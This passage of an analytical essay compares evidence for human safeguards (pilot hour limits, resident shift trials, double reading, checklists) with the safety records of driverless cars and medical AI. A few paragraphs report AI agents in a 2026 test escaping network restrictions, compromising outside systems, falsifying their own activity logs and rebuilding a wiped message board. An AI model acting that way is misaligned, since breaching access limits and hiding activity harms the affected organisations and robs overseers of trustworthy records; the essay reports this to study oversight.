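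The cap of 110 flying hours a month fits this pattern. If the pattern is general, we needn't despair that machine safeguards don't yet form a complete system, and AI companies can start work without waiting for a treaty. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company begin by publishing who can stop its systems, and how long it takes to build a new system compared with how long outsiders need to check it.

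However, the survey is weak evidence for the pattern. Its table classifies the fifty arrangements by the question about control each one illustrates, and doesn't systematically record how each began. Some, such as Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, are hardly safeguards. One arrangement, the inspection of missile sites under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required two parties to agree from the start. The researchers also chose arrangements that people still remember, so the list can't show how many first rules led to nothing further. They call the examples illustrations and say they aren't evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI.

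Safeguards that start small can also take decades to develop. For circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, the table lists a stock exchange rule from 1988. Narayanan and Kapoor cite them as a response to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators in 2010 were extending an idea that was already 22 years old. For pilots, 83 years passed between the first monthly cap and limits based on sleep research.

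### Whether machine errors are quicker to study

Optimists can reply that fatigue was unusually hard to study. Nobody can measure it directly or repeat a crashed aircraft's last flight with a rested crew. Even near misses were hard to count. In 1995 the FAA was relying partly on incidents that pilots had chosen to report to NASA. Over nearly a decade, those included 200 fatigue reports from commuter and air taxi pilots and only "several" from pilots at the larger airlines.

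Developers can log every input and output of an AI system and search the logs later for errors. An airline could not search its past flights for tired pilots in the same way. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal tests had got past network restrictions and compromised parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

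Engineers can also replay a failure if they have kept the inputs and the version of the program. They can change one thing and see whether the mistake disappears. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so one replay proves little, but replays are easy to repeat. If a model makes a certain mistake in one run out of a hundred, 300 independent runs have about a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

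Narayanan and Kapoor describe a fault that researchers could trace to a specific input. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Once such a fault is found, the developer can correct it in every hospital's copy, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. But hospitals were already using Epic's program when the fault was found. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditors to get much better at catching such problems beforehand, but concede that "we are not there yet".

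Ordinary software is the most encouraging precedent for shared fixes. On the early internet, self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how developers responded with automated testing, rewards for people who report flaws, and better ways to distribute fixes. Most of this happened without restrictions on who could have a computer. They admit the transition was painful and that government intervention might have reduced the harm.

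AI agents can undermine some of these advantages. In the OpenAI incident, agents falsified their own activity logs, so investigators can rely on a log only if the agent can't alter it. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used to communicate and wiped their message board, but the agents made a new board within days of testing resuming. Engineers had removed one route but not whatever led the agents to look for it. A correction also may not reach every copy of a model, because once a developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), anyone can keep running the faulty version.

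Diagnosis was also slower than one might expect from the logs. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Two months is very quick by aviation's standards, but less quick relative to the pace of AI development. An article in Lawfare cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. By November 2026 METR's estimate had fallen to about 3.6 months.

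Faster study also shortens only the part of the delay caused by ignorance, and for pilots that part ended long before the 2012 rule. In June 1994 Donald Hudson, who chaired an FAA working group on pilots' hours, reported that the science was already clear enough to set a minimum standard without unfairly penalising airlines. The 1995 proposal contained the same 14-hour maximum and ten hours of rest as the 2012 rule, though it lacked the shorter limits for night work. Disputes about cost and waiting for someone to force a decision took up most of the next two decades.

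Better records might also have shortened those disputes. Airlines opposed both proposals partly by saying that the FAA lacked data, and a log of every tired pilot's mistakes would have weakened that argument. The cargo exemption fits the optimists' case less well, because it depended on who would pay and how much a prevented crash was worth. An AI company that loses customers when its system fails has a good reason to find and correct the fault quickly. It has much less reason when the harm falls on other people, or when nobody can show which system caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor see this problem in social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

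## The case for judging machines by results alone

Some writers would accept machines without the missing safeguards, provided the machines made few enough mistakes. They argue that a safeguard is useful only because it reduces the errors that reach patients, passengers or customers, so machines should be judged by the rate of those errors, whatever mix of skill and checking produces it. The FAA limits pilots' hours because pilots get tired, for example, so software, which doesn't, needs no such limit.

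Judging by results doesn't always favour machines. The clerk in the invoice example was a better choice than the equally error-prone program, because checking left only 1 per cent of the clerk's invoices wrong. But a program that got 0.5 per cent of invoices wrong would be better than the clerk even if nobody caught its mistakes. An employer who kept the clerk while waiting for a still better program would end up with more wrong invoices, and the same decision on a road or in a hospital would lead to more injuries.

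The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2025), he compared deaths on US roads to losing a full passenger plane every day. He thought crash data from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, looked almost too good to be true. In a newspaper article that Schneier on Security quotes, Slotkin wrote that "when an intervention works this clearly, you change what you do," and pointed out that researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical.

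Schneier set this beside the opposite argument, from an author of a book on driverless cars, that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the road tests have had. But patients die during many cancer drug trials, and the relevant comparison is between death rates with and without the drug. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* applies the same reasoning to cars: "The human driver is the control group." Slotkin's comparison has a different weakness, because drug trials assign patients at random so that both groups face similar risks, and nobody assigns car journeys that way.

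Judging machines by results also changes how much their strange mistakes matter. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) notes that driverless cars do things people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police have drawn their guns. Kelsey Piper replies in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that driverless cars also do safe things people wouldn't, and that the obvious question is which happens more often. Piper, whose wife works at Google, thinks we can answer it from the crash data.

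Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to be better than doctors at tasks such as diagnosis, whether or not the doctors use AI. They think doctors who corrected a superior AI would probably make its results worse. Suppose the AI gets two cases in a hundred wrong. A doctor who fixes one of those errors but overrules three correct answers leaves four patients with the wrong diagnosis, so the safeguard doubles the error rate. One of the essay's four authors, Vinod Khosla, is a technology investor.

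John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, disagrees. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he insists that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He may be right about what patients want, but researchers can measure whether a doctor's review leaves fewer errors.

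### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

An early version of the argument dates from 2017, when developers were still testing small fleets with trained drivers behind the wheel. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how many lives would be lost by holding automated cars to a strict safety standard. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their study. Its scenarios are out of date, since they had people buying automated cars in 2020, but Waymo still cites it.

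Kalra and Groves built a model that projects road deaths with and without automated cars. It allows for how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, whether people drive more as a result, and whether ordinary cars become safer too. They compared allowing sales once automated cars were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across 500 scenarios, earlier release usually saved more lives in the short term and always did so in the long term.

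In one example, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and cover 80 per cent of all miles by 2060. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting wastes years in which the cars could have prevented crashes. It also slows their improvement, because they learn from driving and a small fleet doesn't drive much. Waiting saved nearly as many lives as early release only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

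Kalra thought the right threshold for regulators to allow driverless cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry and cost more lives than delaying the cars' introduction. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the study.

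### What driving records have shown since

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published percentages imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where average human drivers would have had about 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024. Those are reductions of 95 and 82 per cent, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

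To estimate how human drivers would have performed, Waymo's researchers took police records from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They raised the human injury rate because drivers don't report every crash to the police, but they didn't raise the rate for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. They couldn't match the two sets of driving by time of day.

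An outside analysis would be more reassuring, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has done one for a smaller set of miles. It counted only crashes serious enough that police would probably have recorded them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

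These records strengthen the case against waiting any longer but weaken RAND's case for early mass sales. Waymo achieved its results with roughly 3,000 vehicles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. That is close to the rapid improvement without widespread use that Kalra and Groves had thought implausible. Keeping barely-better cars off the market may therefore have led to fewer deaths than they feared. Keeping test vehicles off public roads would probably have slowed the improvement, since Waymo's cars gained much of their experience there.

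Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and had been involved in two fatal crashes, neither of which they seem to have caused. Zipper cites a researcher who calculated that this is about 64 million miles per death, which is worse than the American average of about 80 million.

Piper objected in The Argument that this calculation compares two different things. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure divides that death by both cars' miles, whereas the Waymo figure divides it by Waymo's miles alone. She estimates that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which makes Waymo slightly better than human drivers. One more fatal crash would have reversed her comparison, and one fewer would have reversed the researcher's. At the national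 rate, we would expect only three or four deaths in 271 million miles. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear answer would require one to two billion miles.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

A measured error rate holds only for the conditions it was measured in. Waymo's figures come from surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. When San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025 and the traffic lights went out, many Waymos stopped where they were and blocked major junctions. In 2026 the company suspended service in San Antonio after one of its cars ended up on a flooded road.

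Most of us can roughly predict what a person will do at a dead traffic light, even if that person has never seen one before, but it is harder to predict what a machine will do. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95 per cent of driverless cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that people find routine. So we can't assume that a car that copes with a difficult junction will also cope with an easy one.

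The usual reply is that people's skill in such conditions is assumed more often than it is measured. Piper points out that human drivers also drive into floodwater. Nobody seems to know how often they do so per flooded road they encounter, because official mileage figures don't include driving conditions. Waymo has the same problem comparing its cars with sober drivers alone. Federal officials estimate that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of crashes that damage only property.

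That reply works against anyone who claims that people drive better in floods, but it doesn't make the two records equal. The national death rate already includes deaths involving snow, freeways and drunk drivers, so it limits how badly people can be driving in any common condition, even though nobody can completely separate the effects of each. Waymo's record doesn't provide such a limit for conditions its cars have rarely driven in.

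A supporter of judging by results can accept this and allow machines only in the conditions the evidence covers. A good record on San Francisco's streets would justify allowing the cars there, but not in a Minnesota winter. Each new place then tests whether the results carry over. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. Over 8.6 million miles there, its cars had 87 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, within the range of 65 to 90 per cent for its other cities. This is some evidence that the results carry over to a new city, but not that they carry over to a new climate.

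Software updates can also turn a tested machine into a partly untested one. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates and count incidents afresh. That would make it almost impossible to prove safety from deaths, because few versions would last for a billion miles. Using injuries looks practical. Two million miles would bring seven or eight injury crashes at the human rate but only one or two at Waymo's current rate, and Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. A dangerous update could show up in the figures within weeks, but only after it had hurt people, so testing before release is still necessary.

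### Rare, severe and repeated errors

A good average can hide a few terrible errors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car then drove another 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian beneath it. An average can also hide an error that every copy of a program repeats. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and the company issued a recall that covered more than 3,000 vehicles, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group.

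Both problems can be measured. Serious injuries can be counted separately, and Waymo's reduction is larger for those than for injuries in general. Its figures are also broken down by type of crash, so anyone worried about a particular kind can look it up. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it.

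Investigators can also count how many vehicles share a fault and how long it lasts. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* traces the violations in Atlanta from the start of the school year in September 2025. Waymo introduced a fix in November and issued the recall on 10 December, but another violation occurred as late as 12 January 2026. One update can reach every car in a fleet, but it may not fix the fault.

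The school buses also show a gap in the crash figures. Illegally passing a bus or blocking a junction during a power cut doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something. Someone who judges by results therefore has to count dangerous behaviour as well as injuries. Faults that depend on a rare event are even harder to assess, because 3,000 cars caught in the same power cut are closer to one test than to 3,000.

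Choosing what to count is also difficult in medicine. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that many studies in which AI outperforms doctors measure single steps, such as choosing a test, and often use simulated patients. In a randomised trial at primary care clinics in Kenya, a language model that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Ranji wants researchers to compare what happens to real patients before AI replaces doctors, whether they work alone or with AI. High diagnostic scores are no substitute for such comparisons, which a large Swedish trial of AI in mammography has shown to be feasible.

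## How well the human safeguards work

The safeguards around human workers should be tested the way Ranji wants medical AI tested, by comparing what happens to real patients. Those who urge caution, those who expect machines to catch up and those who judge by results alone all tend to assume that these safeguards work fairly well.

Fatigue is a well-established cause of mistakes, but knowing why people make mistakes doesn't show whether a rule against them works. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, covering 959 residents and 1,028 other people. After up to 30 hours without sleep, participants did about 1.5 standard deviations worse on a wide variety of tests. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a drop of that size puts an average person level with the worst 7 per cent or so of rested people. The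 effect was smaller in residents than in the others.

But a rule that shortens shifts affects how many patients each doctor looks after and how often doctors hand patients over to each other, as well as how much doctors sleep. Researchers have to study the rule itself to learn its net effect.

### Limits on residents' hours

Two large trials tested the ACGME's 2011 limits by letting some training programmes ignore them. In one, the FIRST trial, researchers randomly assigned 119 surgical programmes either to follow the limits or to set their own shift lengths and rest periods within the 80-hour week. The investigators' summary, FIRST Trial's *Study Details*, covers 138,691 patients. Under the flexible schedules, 9.1 per cent of patients died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0 per cent under the standard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Residents on flexible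 schedules were less often dissatisfied with the continuity of their patients' care, but more often dissatisfied with their time for rest.

FIRST was a weaker test of long shifts than its size suggests. Lark and colleagues note that residents in the flexible programmes used their extra freedom only once or twice a month. The standard rules already let senior residents work 24 hours, so the two groups differed mainly in the shifts of first-year residents, most of whom spend less than half their time in the operating room.

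The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes in the academic year 2015–16. It compared how much deaths within 30 days of admission changed from the year before in flexible and standard programmes. Mortality fell from 12.6 to 12.5 per cent in the flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent in the standard ones, so the flexible programmes improved by about 0.4 percentage points less. Allowing for chance, the true gap could have been as large as 0.93 points. That was within the one-point margin set for the trial, so flexible schedules counted as noninferior. They didn't pass the same test for readmissions within 30 days or for prolonged hospital stays.

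The trial passed only narrowly, even with a generous margin. In *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, Hopkins calculated that a one-point rise in the death rate would have meant 2,646 additional deaths in the trial. Nobody predicted that many, but a trial with this margin could have missed a good part of such an increase. Hopkins also objected that residents in both groups worked the same number of hours and that programmes made little use of 28-hour shifts. He thought deaths were a poor measure because a first-year resident's order passes through senior doctors, pharmacists and nurses before it reaches the patient, and they catch many of the mistakes.

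Residents on standard schedules did better, however, on a smartphone test of alertness, the journalist Gene Emery reported. Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher in Boston, told him that the trial did not prove that depriving doctors of sleep is safe.

In July 2017 the ACGME again allowed first-year residents to work for 24 hours, plus up to four more. It also let residents choose to stay longer to follow a patient or learn from an important case. Lark and colleagues write that the FIRST and iCOMPARE trials both guided this decision, but only FIRST's findings on patient safety had been published by then. iCOMPARE's mortality results came out in 2019.

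Czeisler was also an investigator in a third trial, ROSTERS, which counted errors directly. Between 2013 and 2017, six paediatric intensive care units each spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. Physicians followed the residents around the clock, for a total of about 72,000 hours, and nurses searched the patients' charts. Two other physicians, who didn't know which schedule was in force, then classified each suspected error.

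Residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79.0 on the longer ones, although the investigators had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors. Adjusted for differences between units and periods, the rate was 53 per cent higher on the shorter shifts.

Tiredness can't easily explain the rise in errors. Residents on the shorter shifts slept about 53 hours a week instead of 49, and did better on tests of attention. Handovers are a possible cause, since all six units handed over more patients each evening. But errors clearly rose at only three of the units, and at one they fell by about three quarters.

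Workload fits the pattern better. The units mostly shortened shifts without adding enough residents, so each resident looked after an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. Errors rose at the three units where residents already had the most patients and fell at the one where they had the fewest. Still, the investigators couldn't determine the effect of shorter shifts, because the result depended on how they adjusted for workload. Shorter shifts seemed to cut errors by 46 per cent when they used the exact number of patients per resident, but to raise errors by 32 per cent when they sorted those numbers into three groups.

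An earlier trial by several of the same researchers, from 2004, supports the workload explanation. It found that residents made 36 per cent more serious errors on a schedule with long shifts than on one with a 16-hour limit. The hospital had added a fourth resident to the usual three during the months with shorter shifts, so the trial tested a different safeguard from the later one, which limited hours largely without adding staff. The ACGME's 2011 rule was closer to the safeguard in the later trial, because it came with neither firm limits on workload nor money for more doctors.

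Pooling more studies hasn't settled whether shorter shifts for doctors reduce patient deaths. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomised. In the studies of shifts limited to 16 hours or less, patients' odds of dying within 30 days were 16 per cent lower with the limit. But when the reviewers pooled only the randomised trials that measured deaths, they found no significant difference, and the estimate slightly favoured longer shifts.

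Most of the other studies compared hospitals before and after a rule changed, but patients may do better over several years for many other reasons. Daitch and colleagues tested for this by leaving out studies that spanned more than five years, and the apparent benefit of shorter shifts disappeared outside surgery. The randomised result is probably more reliable, though it shares the weaknesses of FIRST and iCOMPARE.

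The ACGME commissioned its own review as it began a three-year revision of its requirements. Lark and colleagues published the review in October 2025, without the journal's usual peer review. Two of the five authors had also worked on FIRST. They examined 24 studies and found no clear link between hours rules and deaths, readmissions or length of stay. They found reasonable agreement that working more than 80 hours a week is associated with worse outcomes, but no agreement about shifts longer than 24 hours. ROSTERS used outside observers and reviewers to measure errors, while several studies that found harm from long shifts relied on residents' own reports.

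Shorter shifts may protect residents better than they protect patients, because pharmacists and senior doctors can correct a tired resident's mistakes at work but can't help if the resident falls asleep while driving home. In one study that Daitch and colleagues include, first-year residents reported 24 per cent fewer car crashes and over 40 per cent fewer injuries from needles and other sharp objects after the 2011 limits. These figures are also self-reported, and people may misremember.

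Lark and colleagues suggest that mistakes in ordering medicines would show the effects of fatigue more clearly than deaths do. They add that these mistakes are hard to study on a large scale because hospitals have several layers of checks to catch them, but the existence of those checks doesn't show how well they work.

### Second readers of mammograms

Checking is easier to study when researchers know what each person would have decided alone. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 breast screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each examination without knowing each other's opinion. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader had flagged, whereas Norwegian radiologists discuss their disagreements.

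The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (about one in five) had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 (about one in seven) had cancer. We would expect this lower rate if the first readers had already found most of the obvious cancers. The programme found one extra cancer for about every 1,200 examinations that a second radiologist read.

The Dutch results agree well with the Norwegian ones. The second readers alone found about 12 per cent of the cancers that the two radiologists detected between them. If the first readers alone found about as many, only one radiologist found 23 or 24 per cent of the cancers, compared with 23 per cent in Norway.

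A further 162 women developed cancer before their next screening. Both radiologists missed another six cancers, which were found only because the staff who took the images had raised concerns. A first reader working alone would therefore have missed 250 cancers, and the second reader caught 82 of them, or about a third. The second reader's share of the visible cancers must have been higher, since some of the 162 were not visible on the original images.

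These results are easier to interpret than the trials of working hours because both readers judged the same women, so differences in patients or staffing between hospitals cannot explain them. However, Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists who know a colleague will also read the images may be less careful than they would be alone. If so, the comparison exaggerates what the second reader adds.

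It is also uncertain how much the extra cancers matter. Of the invasive tumours that only the second reader found, 59 per cent were of the least aggressive grade, compared with 40 per cent of those the first reader found. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the woman. The benefit of double reading may also depend on how a programme handles disagreement between readers. Coolen and colleagues cite studies of a programme with arbitration in which double reading found about as many cancers as single reading, although those studies included fewer women.

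### Double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In principle this is the same safeguard as a second radiologist, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

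An older study did find a difference, with 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018). The older study's researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered to patients. Yet it amounts to one error fewer for about every 1,160 double checks, almost the same yield as the second radiologist's one cancer per 1,200 examinations. A missed cancer is nearly always serious, while a medication error can be anything from a slightly late tablet to a fatal dose. For chemotherapy, a yield of one in 1,160 might easily justify a second nurse's time.

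The results are weak partly because nurses often skip the check. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues cite, the share of doses checked ranged from about half to almost all. Nurses sometimes skip the check because of interruptions, crowded medication rooms, heavy workloads or the lack of a free second nurse. They also skip it deliberately when the risk seems low or when they trust their own accuracy and their colleague's. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it removes the check when a nurse is confident and wrong.

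Nurses who do the second check may not do it independently. If one nurse reads out the dose she has calculated and asks a colleague to confirm it, the colleague already has an answer in mind. A junior nurse may hesitate to contradict a senior one. Hospital records usually show only that somebody signed for the second check, so researchers using them may count a glance and a full recalculation as the same thing.

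Two nurses doing a double check work in the same room, read the same prescription and often share habits. Even if both are careful, poor lighting or a misleading order may lead them into the same error. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 45 per cent agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check, for instance in a calculation.

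Each nurse may also try less hard because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. In the Swiss survey, 95 per cent found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. About 15 per cent admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but twice as many said that some of their colleagues did.

Even so, 92 per cent of the nurses thought the extra safety justified the resources, although 28 per cent said the check was often a superficial routine. Their support may come partly from familiarity. Schwappach and colleagues describe a hospital study in which nurses strongly opposed a change to single checking, but a year and a half later welcomed it and felt more accountable for the medicines they gave.

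### Surgical checklists

Two large studies of surgical checklists reached different conclusions. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO's list in hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied what happened when nearly every hospital in a province adopted one. Both compared patients before and after the change:

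| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

In the WHO study, both falls were too large to put down to chance. In Ontario, neither was statistically significant.

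Neither study had a control group, so other changes during the same months could have affected the results. This is a greater worry for the WHO study, whose hospitals did more than introduce a list. They had volunteered a local leader and management support. Before starting, the researchers told each local leader where the hospital's care had fallen short, and later visited every site. The fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where mortality dropped from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance.

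The improvement was also larger than the measured changes in care can easily explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Teams completed all six for 34.2 per cent of patients before the checklist and 56.7 per cent afterwards, a gain of 22.5 points. Across all patients, the complication rate fell by four points from 11 per cent. If the whole benefit had gone to the extra 22.5 per cent who received all six steps, their rate would have had to fall by nearly 18 points, which is more than the average starting rate. Some patients will have benefited from receiving four or five steps instead of two. Better teamwork and the presence of researchers may explain more of the improvement.

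The Ontario study leaves more room for a benefit than its headline result suggests. Its range of uncertainty rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the WHO study, but is consistent with a fall of up to a fifth. At Ontario's death rate, a fall of a fifth would save one life in about every 700 operations. The patients were also at lower risk to begin with. About 60 per cent had outpatient procedures, and a fifth of all the operations were on eyes. Deaths also fell slightly among emergency patients and those admitted to hospital, but those falls could have been chance too.

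Defenders of the checklist blamed the way hospitals used it. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the list in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, thought this unlikely, according to *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* in The Hospitalist. The figures also date from 2013, but the hospitals adopted their checklists between 2008 and 2010, so the figures can't show how often teams used the list in the months that Urbach and colleagues studied, or whether team members paid attention to it.

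Critics thought those months came too soon, since a hospital may need more than half a year to change how its surgical teams work. Urbach and colleagues had found similar results over longer and shorter periods. They had also found that hospitals that adopted the list early, and perhaps more willingly, did no better than the rest. But they acknowledged that other studies had matched the WHO's results only where hospitals combined the list with team training or a broader safety programme.

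Poor use probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. This is a better defence of the checklist itself than of a rule requiring it, because the benefit of a rule depends on how ordinary teams use the list. Ontario's government could make hospitals report how often they used it, but had no practical way to make surgeons pay attention during the time out.

Later reviews are somewhat more favourable to the checklist. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* (2023) reports lower mortality and fewer wound infections, but no effect on blood clots in the veins, which the WHO list does not address. This pattern is encouraging, because a general improvement in surgery should have made clots rarer too. However, the paper reviewed the literature in order to design a new checklist, and much of that literature consists of before-and-after studies.

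Reviewers have had trouble finding strong evidence to pool. *Safety of surgery* (2024) searched for meta-analyses of the WHO checklist, found 28 articles and kept three. The checklist is also least common where it may do the most good. In the WHO study, only the poorer hospitals had a clear fall in deaths, yet *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that acceptance remains limited in developing countries.

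### A lower benchmark for machines

Institutions adopted human safeguards, and people came to trust them, often before anyone had strong evidence that they worked. Britain's National Health Service launched a national checklist programme within weeks of the WHO study, five years before the Ontario results. The comparable record that people say machine safeguards lack is therefore partly a history of acceptance, which matters less to a patient than a measured fall in errors.

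This weakens the argument for caution, which depends on checks catching a large share of human errors. Suppose the colleague in the invoice example catches only a third of the clerk's errors, roughly the share the second Dutch radiologist caught, instead of three quarters. Then 2.7 per cent of the clerk's invoices are still wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the program's, and most of the clerk's advantage is gone. A colleague may well catch a larger share of errors in invoices than a radiologist does in mammograms. But an employer who prefers the clerk because somebody checks his work should find out what share of errors the checks catch.

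FIRST and iCOMPARE relaxed one rule in hospitals that kept all their other checks. If those checks caught most of the additional errors, deaths would hardly change, so the disappointing trials don't show that people would be just as safe with no safeguards. Trials of single safeguards will tend to underestimate what several achieve together. A hospital that replaced a resident, a pharmacist and a checking nurse with one AI system would remove several checks at once, which none of these trials tested.

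Researchers still understand the causes of human error better than those of machine error. When ROSTERS found the opposite of what its investigators expected, they already had good reasons to suspect workload and handovers, and had collected data on both. The result suggested a specific next experiment, shorter shifts with enough staff to cover them. Researchers who have no idea why errors occur can do little more than try another safeguard when one fails.

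Regulators often have to act on what they know about an error's cause, without a trial of the safeguard. The FAA used sleep research, accident reports and a computer model to set its limits on pilots' hours, but didn't test the limits themselves in a trial. That was reasonable because the danger was clear and the agency couldn't wait for enough crashes to compare. A safeguard against a machine error whose cause is equally well understood deserves the same provisional trust, without having to pass a randomised trial first.

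## Whether machine errors follow patterns that can be learned

The FAA could limit pilots' hours without a trial because it knew what made pilots err and could anticipate it. Protecting people from machine errors in the same way requires those errors to follow patterns. They might have a cause that is visible from outside, as hours on duty are, or the same mistake might recur whenever the same case does. A pattern must also last long enough to be worth learning, which depends on whether a new model makes mistakes in the same places as the old one. Schneier and Sanders thought language models showed few such patterns, because their mistakes seemed to occur at random across all subjects. Most of the research on their claim dates from 2026, and it only partly supports them.

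### Bias and variance

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Statisticians split the error of such a system into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same every time, and variance is the part that comes from the answers differing among themselves. (Bias in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice or with automation bias.)

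Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 100 milligrams. One program always returns 110. Its squared error is 10 × 10 = 100, and all of it is bias. A second program returns 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its squared error is also 100, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. A third program returns 102 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average answer is 106, so its squared bias is 6 × 6 = 36. Each answer is 4 away from that average, so its variance is 4 × 4 = 16. Its total squared error averages 52, of which variance makes up about 31 per cent.

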